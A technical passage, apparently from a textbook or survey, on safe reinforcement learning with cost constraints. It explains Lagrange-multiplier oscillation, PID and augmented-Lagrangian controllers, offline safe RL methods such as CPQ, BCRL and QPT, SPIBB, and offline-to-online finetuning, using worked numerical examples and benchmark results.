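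The policy can violate the cost limit repeatedly even when the cost estimate is perfect, because λ depends on the sum of past excesses. λ rises while the cost is above the limit, so it is at its highest when the cost drops back to the limit, and the policy continues to become more cautious. λ then falls while the cost is below the limit. By the time the cost rises back to the limit, λ is at its lowest and the policy is already becoming too risky.

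Stooke and colleagues recognised this as a familiar problem from control engineering. The usual update for λ is an integral controller, which responds only to accumulated error, and poorly tuned integral controllers produce oscillations in which the control lags a quarter of a cycle behind the error. They build on a 1988 analysis by John Platt and Alan Barr. Let x be the policy's parameters, f the negative of the reward and g the cost minus the limit, and treat training as continuous in time, with a dot for the rate of change. The two updates are then

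ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g and λ̇ = αg.

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

This equation has the same form as the one for a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the policy back to the limit, and Aẋ acts as friction. With too little friction, the policy overshoots the limit and swings back.

The harm from these swings depends on when policies act. With continual replay, the agent carries out every swing in the environment. In growing-batch learning, swings during an update phase are harmless because the intermediate policies don't act. But if training stops at the risky end of a swing, the resulting policy acts for a whole round.

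### PID control

Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the integral controller to make a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. After each cost measurement J_c, it computes

Δ = J_c − d,
I ← max(0, I + Δ),
D = max(0, J_c − previous J_c),
λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D),

where K_P, K_I and K_D are constants. With K_P = K_D = 0 this is the ordinary update. Suppose the limit is 20, I = 50, K_I = 0.01 and K_P = 0.05. If the cost is 24, I becomes 54, and λ is 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74. If the next cost is 16, I returns to 50 and λ drops at once to 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. The ordinary update would have given 0.54 and 0.50. In the spring equation, the proportional term adds friction.

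The derivative term responds to rising cost before a violation. With K_D = 0.05, a rise in cost from 12 to 18 adds 0.30 to λ, even though 18 is still below the limit.

The controller was tested with an on-policy method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards. Proportional control removed most of the oscillation, and it reduced violations in all four tasks over a wide range of the integral gain K_I. A large K_I alone also stopped the oscillation, but the cost multiplier λ then jumped between extremes in response to noise, and the reward was lower. Derivative control removed the initial overshoot in an example task.

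They also divide the policy's whole objective by 1 + λ so that a high λ does not cause huge policy updates. At λ = 9, for example, the weights on reward and cost are 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 1 and 9. To make λ mean the same thing in different tasks, they rescale the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. Learning then hardly changed when they multiplied or divided all rewards by 10. The starting value of λ may not suit a policy pretrained on offline data, so it still needs to be chosen carefully when training begins from one.

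The evidence for PID control is mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and the ordinary update, even after considerable tuning. In its car navigation task, PID control had a lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83 against 64). *CSPO* (2026) notes that the extra terms add hyperparameters to tune.

With replayed data, Zhang and colleagues found that λ still oscillated under PID control. When the limit is tight and the first policy is unsafe, the integral grows quickly and takes a long time to shrink. They replace the sum with a weighted average,

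I ← I + w (Δ − I),

where w is between 0 and 1. After 100 updates with an excess of 30, the ordinary sum is 3,000, but the weighted average cannot exceed 30. However, the average decays to zero once the cost settles at the limit, and λ falls with it. If the policy needs a positive λ to stay at the limit, the formula can provide one only while some excess remains. Stooke and colleagues kept the ordinary integral because it removes such lasting violations.

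*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes a newer controller that estimates the disturbances pushing the cost away from its target and compensates for them. The ordinary update and PID control are special cases of this controller. So far it has run only in simulation.

A controller cannot correct a bias in the cost estimate it receives. If the critic underestimates the cost by 5 and the limit is 20, a perfect controller holds the estimate at 20 and the true cost at 25. Li and colleagues say this is why both ordinary and PID-controlled Lagrangian methods often violate constraints when they learn from replayed data.

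### The augmented Lagrangian

Wu and colleagues speed up the response in another way in CAL. They subtract a quadratic penalty from the Lagrangian,

(c/2)(Ĉ − d)²,

where c is a positive constant, not the cost of a step. In the policy's gradient, the penalty has the effect of replacing λ with

λ̃ = max(0, λ − c (d − Ĉ)).

With λ = 0.5, c = 0.1 and a cost limit of 20, a cost estimate of 24 gives an effective multiplier of 0.9, and an estimate of 16 gives 0.1. At 15 or below, the multiplier is zero and the policy update optimizes only reward. The stored λ changes slowly, but the effective multiplier changes as soon as the estimate does.

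The term c(Ĉ − d) plays the same role as the proportional term in PID control. Stooke and colleagues compared the two and found that they affect damping similarly, but the quadratic penalty also introduces a curvature term that may counteract the damping. Wu and colleagues prove that if c is large enough, the combined speed of change in the policy and λ keeps falling near a local optimum, so the policy settles there. Under standard assumptions, the penalty does not move the optimum.

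A faster response also amplifies errors in the cost estimate. In the earlier example, where the true cost is 24 and the critic estimates 19, the effective multiplier is 0.4 when it should be 0.9. The ordinary method would still use 0.5. The augmented Lagrangian therefore needs a cost estimate that is not too low, so CAL uses the ensemble's upper bound for Ĉ.

Related methods add the same kind of stability in other places. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to give each state its own λ. This makes oscillation worse, so the method adds an augmented term that gives immediate feedback. *SGPC* (2026) adds a constraint on the policy, with its own multiplier, to the Lagrangian versions of SAC and another replay-based method.

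### Solving for λ on each batch

Liu and colleagues' constrained variational policy optimisation (CVPO) first works out how likely each action should be, then trains the policy network to match those probabilities. It does not carry λ over from one update to the next.

In the first stage, the E-step, CVPO draws a batch of states from the replay buffer, samples several actions in each from the current policy, and scores them with both critics. It then finds the action probabilities q that maximise predicted reward under two conditions: the average predicted cost must meet the limit, and q must stay close to the current policy. CVPO measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The solution is

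q(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) exp[(Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a)) / η],

where η controls how sharply q favours the best actions. CVPO finds λ and η together by solving a convex problem, which usually has a single solution.

The risky action from the earlier example now has a predicted reward of 10 and a predicted cost of 4. The careful action still has a predicted reward of 8 and a predicted cost of 1, and the policy currently picks each half the time. If the limit on predicted cost is 2, q can give the risky action a probability of at most one third. With η = 2, this requires a λ of about 1.13. Each batch gets its own λ, so errors from earlier updates don't accumulate in it.

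In the second stage, the M-step, CVPO trains the policy to reproduce q by supervised learning, again with a KL limit on the change. If this KL limit is smaller than the one in the E-step and the previous policy met the cost limit, the next E-step is certain to find a solution that meets the cost limit, even after the worst possible M-step. This guarantee assumes that the cost values are correct. If no nearby distribution meets the cost limit, λ grows towards infinity.

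Liu and colleagues tested CVPO on five simulated navigation tasks with ten random seeds each. CVPO kept to the cost limit better than three replay-based methods with PID control, and needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer total violations than the on-policy methods to reach the same reward. Without the KL limit in the M-step, it broke the cost limit in one task and earned little reward in two others. After training, the on-policy methods generally stayed closer to the limit than the three replay-based baselines, which suggests that ordinary Lagrangian updates are not easy to apply to old data.

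CVPO needs more computing time because it scores many sampled actions and solves an optimisation problem for every batch. It also still relies on the cost critic. If the critic estimates the risky action's cost as 2 when it is really 4, a q that picks that action every time appears to meet the limit. Liu and colleagues name better cost estimation as an important topic for future work.

### Trust regions that correct for old data

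Trust-region methods such as CPO allow only a small policy change at each update and choose the best change that keeps the predicted cost within the limit. They normally use fresh data. Kim and Oh adapted them to a replay buffer by estimating the new policy's cost in two parts:

estimated J_c(π′) = J_c(π) + 1/(1 − γ) × E_μ[(π′(a | s) / μ(a | s)) A_c(s, a)].

The estimated cost of the new policy π′ is the cost of the current policy π over its latest 1,000 steps plus a change predicted from replayed data. The prediction uses the advantage A_c(s, a), which is the extra cost of taking action a in state s instead of following π. Each transition is weighted by the probability of its action under π′ divided by its probability under μ, the policy that collected the transition. If μ chose an action 10% of the time and π′ would choose it 40% of the time, the transition gets a weight of 4. The method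 therefore needs the probability of each action under μ to be stored with the data.

The weights correct for the choice of actions but not for the choice of states, since the average still runs over the states that old policies visited. To limit the remaining error, Kim and Oh shrink the permitted step as the policy moves away from the buffer. If K is the KL divergence between the data-collecting policy and the current policy, the largest permitted change is

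δ + K/2 − √(K(δ + K/4)).

With their setting of δ = 0.001, the permitted change is 0.001 at K = 0, about 0.0004 at K = 0.001 and about 0.00008 at K = 0.01. If no policy within the permitted change meets the cost limit, the method ignores reward and only reduces cost.

Kim and Oh tested two versions of their method, one that limits the average cost and another that limits the average of the worst outcomes (CVaR). Across two walking and running tasks, three navigation tasks and a simulated wheeled robot, the two versions had the fewest violations in training and the best ratio of reward to violations. WCSAC, which uses a Lagrange multiplier, learned to stand still in two of the tasks. When Kim and Oh moved the wheeled robot's policies from simulation to a real room with obstacles, the CVaR version and its on-policy predecessor each completed ten episodes without a violation, while CPO had a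 failure.

Treating replayed data as if the current policy had collected it led to more violations, so the correction mattered. The size of each training batch had the largest effect among the buffer settings:

| Setting in one navigation task | Total violations | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Batch of 2,000 steps | 85,211 | 17.1 |
| Batch of 5,000 steps | 45,238 | 14.6 |
| Batch of 10,000 steps | 27,951 | 14.6 |
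| Buffer of 20,000 steps (batch of 5,000) | 52,788 | 14.9 |
| Buffer of 100,000 steps (batch of 5,000) | 45,731 | 15.1 |

The method suits frequent updates better than large rounds. Its standard buffer of 50,000 steps holds data from only the last 50 policies, which are fairly similar. A dataset that also contains the first, poorly performing policies would make K larger and the permitted policy changes tiny. Each update also needs a fresh measurement of the current policy's cost, which is unavailable while a candidate trains between deployments.

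### CAL on benchmarks

Wu and colleagues compared CAL with CVPO, WCSAC and a PID-controlled version of SAC on navigation tasks and on walking and running tasks with a speed limit. CAL earned more reward than all three from limited data and had fewer violations during training. It also reached about the same reward as the best on-policy methods in far fewer steps, although one on-policy method earned more in several navigation tasks. None of the on-policy methods met the cost limit in every task, even with 5 million steps.

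Without the quadratic penalty (c = 0), performance oscillated severely, and both reward and safety suffered. Larger values of c reduced the oscillation but slowed the growth in reward. Wu and colleagues used c = 10 in most tasks and 100 or 1,000 in three others, so a value that works for one task may not work for another.

To check whether CAL's high update-to-data ratio explained its advantage, Wu and colleagues gave the other methods up to 20 updates per step in two tasks. Those methods earned more reward, but their violations did not decrease.

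### An advertising trial with weekly updates

Wu and colleagues also tested CAL in growing-batch learning at the delivery company Meituan, where several of them worked. Advertisers on its platform set a target return on their spending, and an automatic policy bids for ad slots on their behalf. The policy's action is a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that scales a standard bid. The aim is to maximise advertisers' total payments while keeping each advertiser's return above its target.

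The trial lasted four weeks and covered 47,244 advertisers and 204.8 million bidding records. Each week a fixed policy produced 51.2 million records, and the policy could change only once a week, using data sampled from the accumulated history. Results for the last two weeks were:

| Method | Payments, week 3 | Violations, week 3 | Payments, week 4 | Violations, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | 208.65 | 18.15% | 226.37 | 17.26% |
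| CUP | 59.47 | 20.88% | 95.80 | 19.50% |
| SAC with PID control | 29.71 | 23.12% | 58.22 | 23.07% |
| CVPO | 25.20 | 21.38% | 51.06 | 20.52% |
| WCSAC | 0 | 22.57% | 25.61 | 22.70% |

CUP is an on-policy method that first improves the reward and then moves the policy back towards the cost limit. Advertisers' payments were higher under CAL (226.37) than under CUP (95.80). They may not have been 2.4 times as high, because the figures are normalised to protect business data and WCSAC's zero may be a baseline rather than a week without payments.

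According to the paper's appendix, the trial was a live online experiment in which each advertiser switched among the policies trained by the different methods, so that differences between advertisers would not distort the comparison. The paper reports a single figure for each method in each week, without margins of error.

The method counts an advertiser's revenue as negative cost, so every advertiser starts below target and reaches it only as sales come in. A policy can therefore break the limit by bidding too little, whereas in the robot tasks standing still is usually safe.

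Violations stayed common under every method. CAL had the lowest violation rate in both weeks, but its rate in week 4 was still more than one in six, only 0.89 percentage points lower than in week 3.

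## Keeping the new policy within what the data supports

In the Meituan trial, each candidate policy learned from bids that earlier policies had placed. Every long round of growing-batch learning contains a similar offline learning problem, in which the learner makes thousands of updates before its predictions can be tested by deploying a policy.

### How a critic misjudges an untried action

Suppose a delivery robot has driven towards a wall at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 metres per second, with average total costs of 1, 2 and 3. A critic that fits a straight line to these points predicts a cost of 5 at 1 metre per second. The true cost is 12, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed and the robot can no longer stop in time. If the cost limit is 6 and faster driving earns more reward, the new policy will drive at 1 metre per second.

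The difference of 7 is extrapolation error. Further training on the same data does not reduce it, because no stored transition contains the action and so there is no target to correct the prediction. The Bellman update also passes the error on to earlier steps. The critic's training loss can be close to zero throughout, since it is computed only on recorded actions.

### An early method that relied on broad data

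Le and colleagues gave an early formulation of learning under constraints from a fixed dataset. They treat the problem as a game between a policy and the multiplier λ, and repeat three steps:

1. With λ fixed, learn the policy with the best combination of reward and weighted cost.
2. Estimate that policy's reward and cost from the same data, using fitted Q evaluation.
3. Shift weight towards the constraints that the policy breaks.

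The result is a mixture of all the policies found along the way. The system picks one at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. If half the policies have an expected cost of 0.05 and half 0.15, the mixture just meets a limit of 0.1, even though half of its policies exceed it.

Le and colleagues prove that the mixture comes close to the best reward and approximately meets every constraint, provided that the data cover the states and actions that any sequence of policies might produce. The coverage is sufficient if no policy visits any state more than L times as often as it appears in the data, and the behaviour policy takes every action with probability above 1/M. The error bound then grows with the square root of LM. In the robot example, the data never contain a speed of 1 metre per second, so no finite M meets this condition.

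The experiments used data with some variety. In a grid world with holes in the ice, the data were 5,000 episodes from a policy that took the shortest route but made random mistakes. The learned policy kept the chance of falling in below the 10% limit and reached the goal about as well as an online learner that ignored the holes. In a car-racing game, the method learned from about 94,000 transitions with camera images and 12 possible actions. It met limits on braking and distance from the lane centre, each set at 75% of an unconstrained driver's level.

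### Distance, support and uncertainty

Most later methods assume that coverage is incomplete and restrain the policy, many by limiting its distance from the behaviour policy. BRAC penalises the KL divergence between the two policies. BCQ trains a generative model of the recorded actions and allows only small changes to actions sampled from that model. TD3+BC penalises the squared difference between the policy's action and the recorded one.

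A new policy's distance from the behaviour policy can be a poor measure of how well the data support its actions. Suppose the behaviour policy brakes 90% of the time in some state and steers around the obstacle 10% of the time. After 100,000 visits, the data contain 10,000 examples of steering, plenty to estimate its cost. But a limit of 0.5 on the KL divergence prevents the new policy from steering more than about half the time, even if steering is clearly better. In growing-batch learning, this kind of limit also keeps the new policy close to old behaviour that the learner has already improved on.

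Implicit Q-learning (IQL) instead trains its critics only on recorded actions, so they never have to estimate the value of an action that isn't in the data. It estimates the value of a state with an asymmetric squared error, which weights actions better than the estimate by τ and worse ones by 1 − τ. If three equally common actions are worth 2, 4 and 10, an ordinary average gives 5.3, while τ = 0.9 gives 8.7, close to the best action in the data. A τ below 0.5 moves the estimate toward the lowest values, so a cost critic can use it to approximate the lowest cost among recorded actions.

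Pessimistic methods let the policy propose any action but make the predicted outcome look worse when it is uncertain. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the predicted reward of the policy's own actions relative to recorded ones, and the ensemble margins described earlier raise the predicted cost. In the robot example, a margin would add little to the predicted cost if all the critics extrapolated from the three points along nearly the same straight line.

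### Why imitation does not make a policy safe

All these restraints keep the policy near the data, and the data may contain unsafe behaviour. Guo and colleagues prove a bound that shows how little closeness guarantees by itself. If the KL divergence between the learned policy and the behaviour policy is at most ε in both directions, then

cost of the learned policy ≤ cost of the behaviour policy + (c_max + γA)√(2ε) / (1 − γ)²,

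where c_max is the largest cost of one step and A measures how the behaviour policy's actions compare in cost with the learned policy's. Even at ε = 0 the bound only returns the behaviour policy's own cost, which may be over the limit. The margin is also enormous. With γ = 0.99, c_max = 1 and A = 0, an ε of 0.01 allows about 1,400 in extra cost, although no policy can have a discounted cost above 100. Reducing the margin to 1 would take an ε of five billionths.

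Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, tested plain imitation on 26 simulated robot and driving tasks from DSRL, a public collection of datasets for safe offline learning. A policy that imitated the whole dataset exceeded the cost limit on all 26 tasks, by factors of 1.5 to 19.

Imitating only the episodes that met the limit is safer, but the resulting policy can still break the limit. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on eight tasks with a tight limit of 5, and the policy broke the limit on seven. A likely cause is that copying errors build up over an episode. The filter also discards the most rewarding behaviour, which often comes from episodes that were unsafe only in part.

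### CPQ: treating unsupported actions as unsafe

*Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) points out that a distance limit and a cost limit can conflict. Suppose half the data come from a safe policy with a cost of 10 and half from an unsafe one with a cost of 50. A policy that matches the mixture has a cost of about 30, so it cannot meet a limit of 20. When Xu, Zhan and Zhu gave each limit its own multiplier, the two multipliers rose in turn and outweighed the reward.

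Their algorithm, CPQ, drops the distance limit and expresses lack of support as a cost:

1. A generative model learns which actions are common in the data. When the policy proposes an action that the model finds unusual, training pushes that action's predicted cost up to about 1.5 times the limit.
2. The reward critic's target becomes r + γQ_r(s′, a′) if Q_c(s′, a′) is within the limit, and just r otherwise.
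3. The policy maximises predicted reward, and actions over the cost limit count as zero.

In the robot example, the predicted cost at 1 metre per second rises from 5 to about 9, above the limit of 6. The policy then chooses the fastest supported speed, 0.6 metres per second. CPQ has no λ because the inflated cost values worked badly in a Lagrangian update. Counting a forbidden action's value as zero is pessimistic only when rewards are positive, which Xu and colleagues assume. If every ordinary action earned a negative reward, the policy would prefer forbidden actions.

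The tests of CPQ used three simulated robots that had to limit the force in their joints. Half of the two million transitions came from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one. CPQ met the limit and earned more reward than the Lagrangian versions of BCQ and a similar method. Le and colleagues' algorithm, adapted to continuous actions, diverged on all three robots because of errors on actions the data did not support.

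CPQ has been less dependable on other tasks. In *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it on 38 DSRL tasks, and it exceeded the cost limit on 11. In two tasks where a simulated car had to reach goals, its cost was five and six times the limit. In the nine driving tasks, it had almost no cost but earned almost no reward. Both failures are possible when a method depends on detecting unusual actions. If the detector misses an unusual action, the critic's underestimate goes uncorrected, and if it flags a common action, the policy loses a useful option. Xu and colleagues saw the second problem in their own tests, where costs sometimes fell well below the limit.

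Results also depend on the implementation and settings. In a task where a simulated car runs between two boundaries, Keswani and colleagues measured CPQ's cost at 10.5 times the limit, while Chemingui and colleagues measured it at 0.2 times the same limit. So a ranking from one paper is weak evidence of how a method will behave elsewhere.

### Newer offline methods

Chemingui and colleagues return to the game between policy and multiplier but remove its most fragile step, the repeated evaluation of policies from old data. Their method, O3SRL, considers only a few values of λ, usually five. For each value it replaces the reward with

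r − λ(c − (1 − γ)d),

so that any ordinary offline algorithm can train on it. With γ = 0.99, d = 5 and λ = 2, a step with a reward of 1 counts as 1.1 if it has no cost and as −0.9 if it has a cost of 1. After every ten gradient steps, a bandit algorithm chooses the next λ and favours values that gave the policy a low combined score. With a limit of 5, O3SRL was the only one of nine methods to comply on all eight tasks, and it had the highest reward among the compliant methods on two.

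Guo and colleagues model the recorded behaviour with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic actions. They then train a simpler policy to stay close to the diffusion model, so the robot never has to run the slow model itself. When the updates for reward and cost conflict, they remove from each the part that opposes the other and average what remains.

Keswani and colleagues' method, FOCAL, trains a critic to predict the worst future violation instead of the total cost. Training increases reward where the critic predicts that a safe course exists, and only reduces the violation where it predicts that none does. In both cases the policy stays close to the recorded actions. While acting, FOCAL generates several candidate actions, varying them less in states close to danger, and picks the most rewarding one that the critic predicts is safe. It met the limit on average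 in all 26 tasks. FISOR, an earlier diffusion-based method, did too, but it took about 18 seconds for 1,000 steps, compared with 1.4 for FOCAL.

### A budget that changes as the agent acts

A method with some of the broadest evidence gives the agent a running cost budget. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) first trains a cost critic that ignores reward and estimates Q*(s, a), the lowest expected future cost that any policy could achieve after taking action a in state s. The agent may take an action only if Q*(s, a) is no more than its remaining budget.

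Subtracting each cost from the budget works when the environment is fully predictable, but can leave the agent stranded when it is not. Suppose the budget is 10, and an action with no immediate cost leads with equal probability to a state with V* = 2 or one with V* = 12. Its lowest expected cost is 7, so the agent may take it. If it is unlucky, the budget is still 10 but no available action costs less than 12. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore update the budget with

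b′ = V*(s′) + (b − Q*(s, a)) / γ.

Ignoring discounting, the new budget is 5 after good luck and 15 after bad luck. It still averages 10, and at least one action always fits within the budget. A policy that follows this rule provably meets the original limit on average if the cost critic is exact. An underestimate of the lowest achievable cost would let the agent take actions that exceed its budget.

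To train the policy, BCRL pairs every recorded transition with randomly chosen budgets large enough to allow its action. This uses all the data and lets one policy work with any budget. The cost critic does not depend on the policy, which avoids the feedback between policy and λ that causes oscillation. BCRL relies on IQL to keep the policy close to these allowed actions and adds no separate penalty for actions the budget does not allow.

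BCRL's average cost was within the limit on all 38 DSRL tasks, and it beat every comparison method on 16. Each result combined three random seeds with three cost limits. An average within the limit can include runs that exceeded it. In one task where a robot had to press buttons, the cost averaged 0.79 times the limit with a standard deviation of 2.10.

Brahmanage and Kumar also trained BCRL on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait and tested it in a simulator. In crowded scenes, the recorded captains came within 555 metres of another ship 30% of the time. BCRL did so 26% of the time and reached its destination in 88% of trials. Another method reduced close encounters to 17% but reached the destination in only 23% of trials. BCRL's improvement of 4 percentage points over the captains was only slightly larger than the standard deviation between training runs, which was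 3 points. The other ships in the simulator followed their recorded routes, so they could not react to a ship that behaved differently.

### A sequence model with two critics

The evidence for QPT, Hu and colleagues' method, is similarly broad. QPT trains a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the next recorded action from recent history and from targets for the remaining reward and cost. Imitation alone would reproduce unsafe behaviour, so the training loss also favours actions with high predicted reward and low predicted cost. To choose an action, QPT tries several pairs of targets, discards the resulting actions whose predicted cost exceeds the remaining allowance, and takes the one with the highest predicted reward from the rest.

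With a limit of 10, QPT complied on all 38 tasks and earned the highest reward on most. Results on a simulated hopping robot show what each part contributes:

| Version of QPT | Reward | Cost relative to limit |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.04 | 1.49 |
| With extra examples for impossible targets | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Also trained with the reward critic | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Also trained with the cost critic instead | 0.15 | 0.22 |
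| Also trained with both critics | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Also with both critics choosing actions | 0.88 | 0.45 |

Hu and colleagues picked the reported configuration for each method from its evaluation scores, preferring the highest reward among those within the limit. An engineer with only a dataset could not do this, so the results show what QPT can achieve with good settings more than what to expect at the first attempt. The training target also looks risky because it uses the lower of two cost estimates, which makes underestimates more likely. Xu and colleagues used the lower of two estimates for reward but deliberately did not for cost.

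### When data keep arriving

All these experiments trained on a fixed dataset, and Chemingui and colleagues list the move from offline to online learning as future work. When the dataset grows, early rounds may supply far fewer transitions than the million or so for which researchers usually tune offline algorithms. Restricting the policy also restricts the data collected in the next round.

Matsushima and colleagues counted deployments and ran BCQ and BRAC again after each one, starting from a random policy. Both methods often made hardly any progress. They suggest that an explicit distance penalty can restrict a policy too much. Repeated deployments compound the problem, because a policy that must resemble random behaviour collects another batch of nearly random data.

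Their own algorithm, BREMEN, works as follows in each round:

1. Train several networks on all the data to predict the next state.
2. Train a policy to imitate the latest batch, and restart the candidate from this copy with added randomness.
3. Simulate episodes, with a randomly chosen network predicting each step, so that the candidate cannot profit for long from the errors of any one network.
4. Improve the candidate on the simulated episodes in a series of small trust-region steps, then deploy it.

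BREMEN relies on the restart and small steps to keep the candidate policy close to the data, with no explicit penalty for leaving it. The number of steps determines how far the candidate can move. If each step may change the policy by a KL divergence of at most δ, then T steps add at most T√(δ/2) to the bound on its total variation distance from the behaviour policy. This distance runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With δ = 0.01, each step adds up to 0.07, so after 15 steps the bound exceeds 1 and no longer constrains the policy. In practice, this approach worked better than an explicit KL penalty, and BREMEN outperformed ME-TRPO even when ME-TRPO had its usual, much larger number of deployments.

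These tasks had no cost limit. If they had one, the restart would copy the last policy's violations along with its useful behaviour, and the simulated episodes would also need reliable cost predictions. A safe learning method that uses BREMEN's loop would therefore still need a cost critic or a budget to keep the candidate policy away from unsafe behaviour in the latest batch.

MUSBO, which DiJia Su and colleagues introduced in 2021 for learning with few deployments, also learns a model of the environment and restrains policy updates according to the model's uncertainty. It updates the policy aggressively where the data support the model's predictions well and gives the update less weight elsewhere. The restraint therefore loosens where new data arrive, while a fixed distance penalty stays equally strong everywhere. MUSBO also seeks out novel data in each deployment. Like BREMEN, it optimises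 reward and has no separate cost limit.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Romain Laroche, Paul Trichelair and Rémi Tachet des Combes published safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) in 2019. The method changes an action's probability in a given state only if the dataset contains enough examples of that action there. It uses a baseline policy and a threshold N. If an action appears fewer than N times in a state, the new policy must give it the same probability as the baseline does. The new policy can distribute the remaining probability freely among the actions that meet the threshold.

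Suppose the baseline brakes with probability 0.5 at some junction, coasts with probability 0.3 and accelerates with probability 0.2. The data contain 60 examples of braking, 40 of coasting and 5 of accelerating, and N is 20. The new policy must still accelerate 20% of the time, but it can move all of the other 80% to braking if that looks best.

SPIBB's guarantee compares the new policy with the baseline. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true value falls short of the baseline's by no more than

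(4V_max / (1 − γ)) √((2/N) log(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)) − (estimated improvement),

where V_max is the largest possible value, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and N = 20, the first term is about 112 times V_max, so the guarantee is empty. Reducing it to a tenth of V_max would take about 25 million visits to each action in each state. A threshold of 20 is a practical rule of caution without a useful guarantee behind it. Applied to cost, the same kind of guarantee would limit only the increase over the baseline, which does not help if the baseline already breaks the limit.

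As the dataset grows, SPIBB lets the policy change the probabilities of more actions. If an action appears 5 times per round in some state and the threshold is 20, the policy must copy the baseline's probability for the first three updates and can change it after the fourth round. But the count rises only if the agent still reaches that state. If the improved policy takes another route and visits the state a fifth as often, the action appears once per round and needs 20 rounds to reach the threshold. If the baseline never takes the action, its count stays at zero and SPIBB never lets the policy take it.

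After several rounds, the designer could use either the original policy or the latest one as the baseline. If counts are exact, the threshold is fixed and no data is deleted, the choice doesn't affect what the new policy may do. An action that is still below the threshold was below it in every earlier round, so every policy since the first has copied its original probability. The choice matters if the system discards old data, because an action that had reached the threshold can then fall below it again. Using the original policy as the baseline would restore the action's original probability, while using the latest policy would keep the learned one.

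Methods that limit how far the new policy can move also depend on which policy they measure from. Staying close to the original policy limits the total change, which keeps the learner near a policy known to be safe but eventually prevents improvement. Staying close to the latest policy lets the learner move further from the original each round, but small increases in cost can add up. If the original policy has a cost of 15, the limit is 20 and each round may add 1, the sixth update can break the limit. A sensible compromise is to stay close to the most recent policy whose measured cost met the limit, and to compare each candidate's predicted cost with the limit rather than with that policy's cost.

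### How much caution is enough

Too little pessimism causes violations, though the resulting data helps correct the critic. Too much can prevent the method from ever collecting the data needed for that correction. If measured costs exceed predictions mainly after actions with few earlier examples, the method relies too heavily on extrapolation. If costs stay far below the limit for several rounds while reward is flat and hardly any new actions pass the support threshold, the method is probably too cautious.

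The SPIBB example shows that no threshold removes the conflict. Suppose an action causes an accident 5% of the time. After 20 visits, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that the data contain no accidents and the action looks perfectly safe. After 100 visits, the chance falls to 0.6%, but those visits take 20 rounds at 5 per round and cause five accidents on average.

Counting accident-free visits becomes impractical for rarer accidents. To be 95% confident that the accident rate is below 5%, an operator needs 59 visits without an accident, or 12 rounds. To be equally confident that it is below 0.1%, the operator needs about 3,000 such visits, or 600 rounds. Evidence about such rare accidents has to come from other sources, such as a simulator, physical limits on the machine, or warning signs that appear more often than the accidents.

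## Starting from an offline policy and dataset

A learner that already has a dataset can train a policy offline instead of starting with random actions, then deploy the policy and keep improving it with the data it collects. Researchers call this offline-to-online reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the learner must still be safe, because online requirements apply as soon as the offline policy starts collecting data.

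The offline stage can provide a policy, its critics, a value of λ and the dataset. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) first tries the simplest transfer, which is to train a policy with the offline method CPQ and then continue training the policy and both critics with SAC-Lagrangian. In one task, BallCircle, a simulated ball earns reward for circling and incurs cost for leaving a safe zone. The offline policy had a reward of 166.0 and a cost of 11.0, against a limit of 20. After 100 online policy updates, the reward had fallen to 54.7 and the cost to zero, so the agent had become more cautious even though the limit allowed it to take more risk.

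### Why pretrained critics hold the agent back

CPQ raises the predicted cost of actions that are rare in the data. Most recorded transitions have no cost, so the critic predicts almost no cost for familiar actions. Suppose a familiar action has a predicted reward of 5 and a predicted cost of 0. An unfamiliar action has a predicted reward of 9 and a true cost of 2, but the offline penalty has raised its predicted cost to 30. At λ = 0.5, the familiar action scores 5 and the unfamiliar one scores −6, so the agent avoids the unfamiliar action even though its correct score is 8.

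Online, the standard critic update has no such penalty, but it removes the old one only slowly in places the agent doesn't visit.

The penalties had also distorted the critics' rankings. For state-action pairs from the BallCircle dataset, the reward critic's predictions had a rank correlation of −0.39 with the returns measured in simulation, so the critic tended to rank pairs with higher returns lower.

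### Re-evaluating the offline policy

Chen and colleagues' method, Marvel, corrects the critics before the policy changes. It keeps the offline policy π₀ fixed and trains both critics on the old data without the penalties. The targets are

reward: r + γ [Q_r(s′, a′) − α log π₀(a′ | s′)],
cost: c + γ [Q_c(s′, a′) − α_c log π₀(a′ | s′)],

where a′ is an action drawn from π₀. Apart from the logarithms, this is the fitted Q evaluation that Le and colleagues used, started from the pretrained critics. It requires no interaction with the environment.

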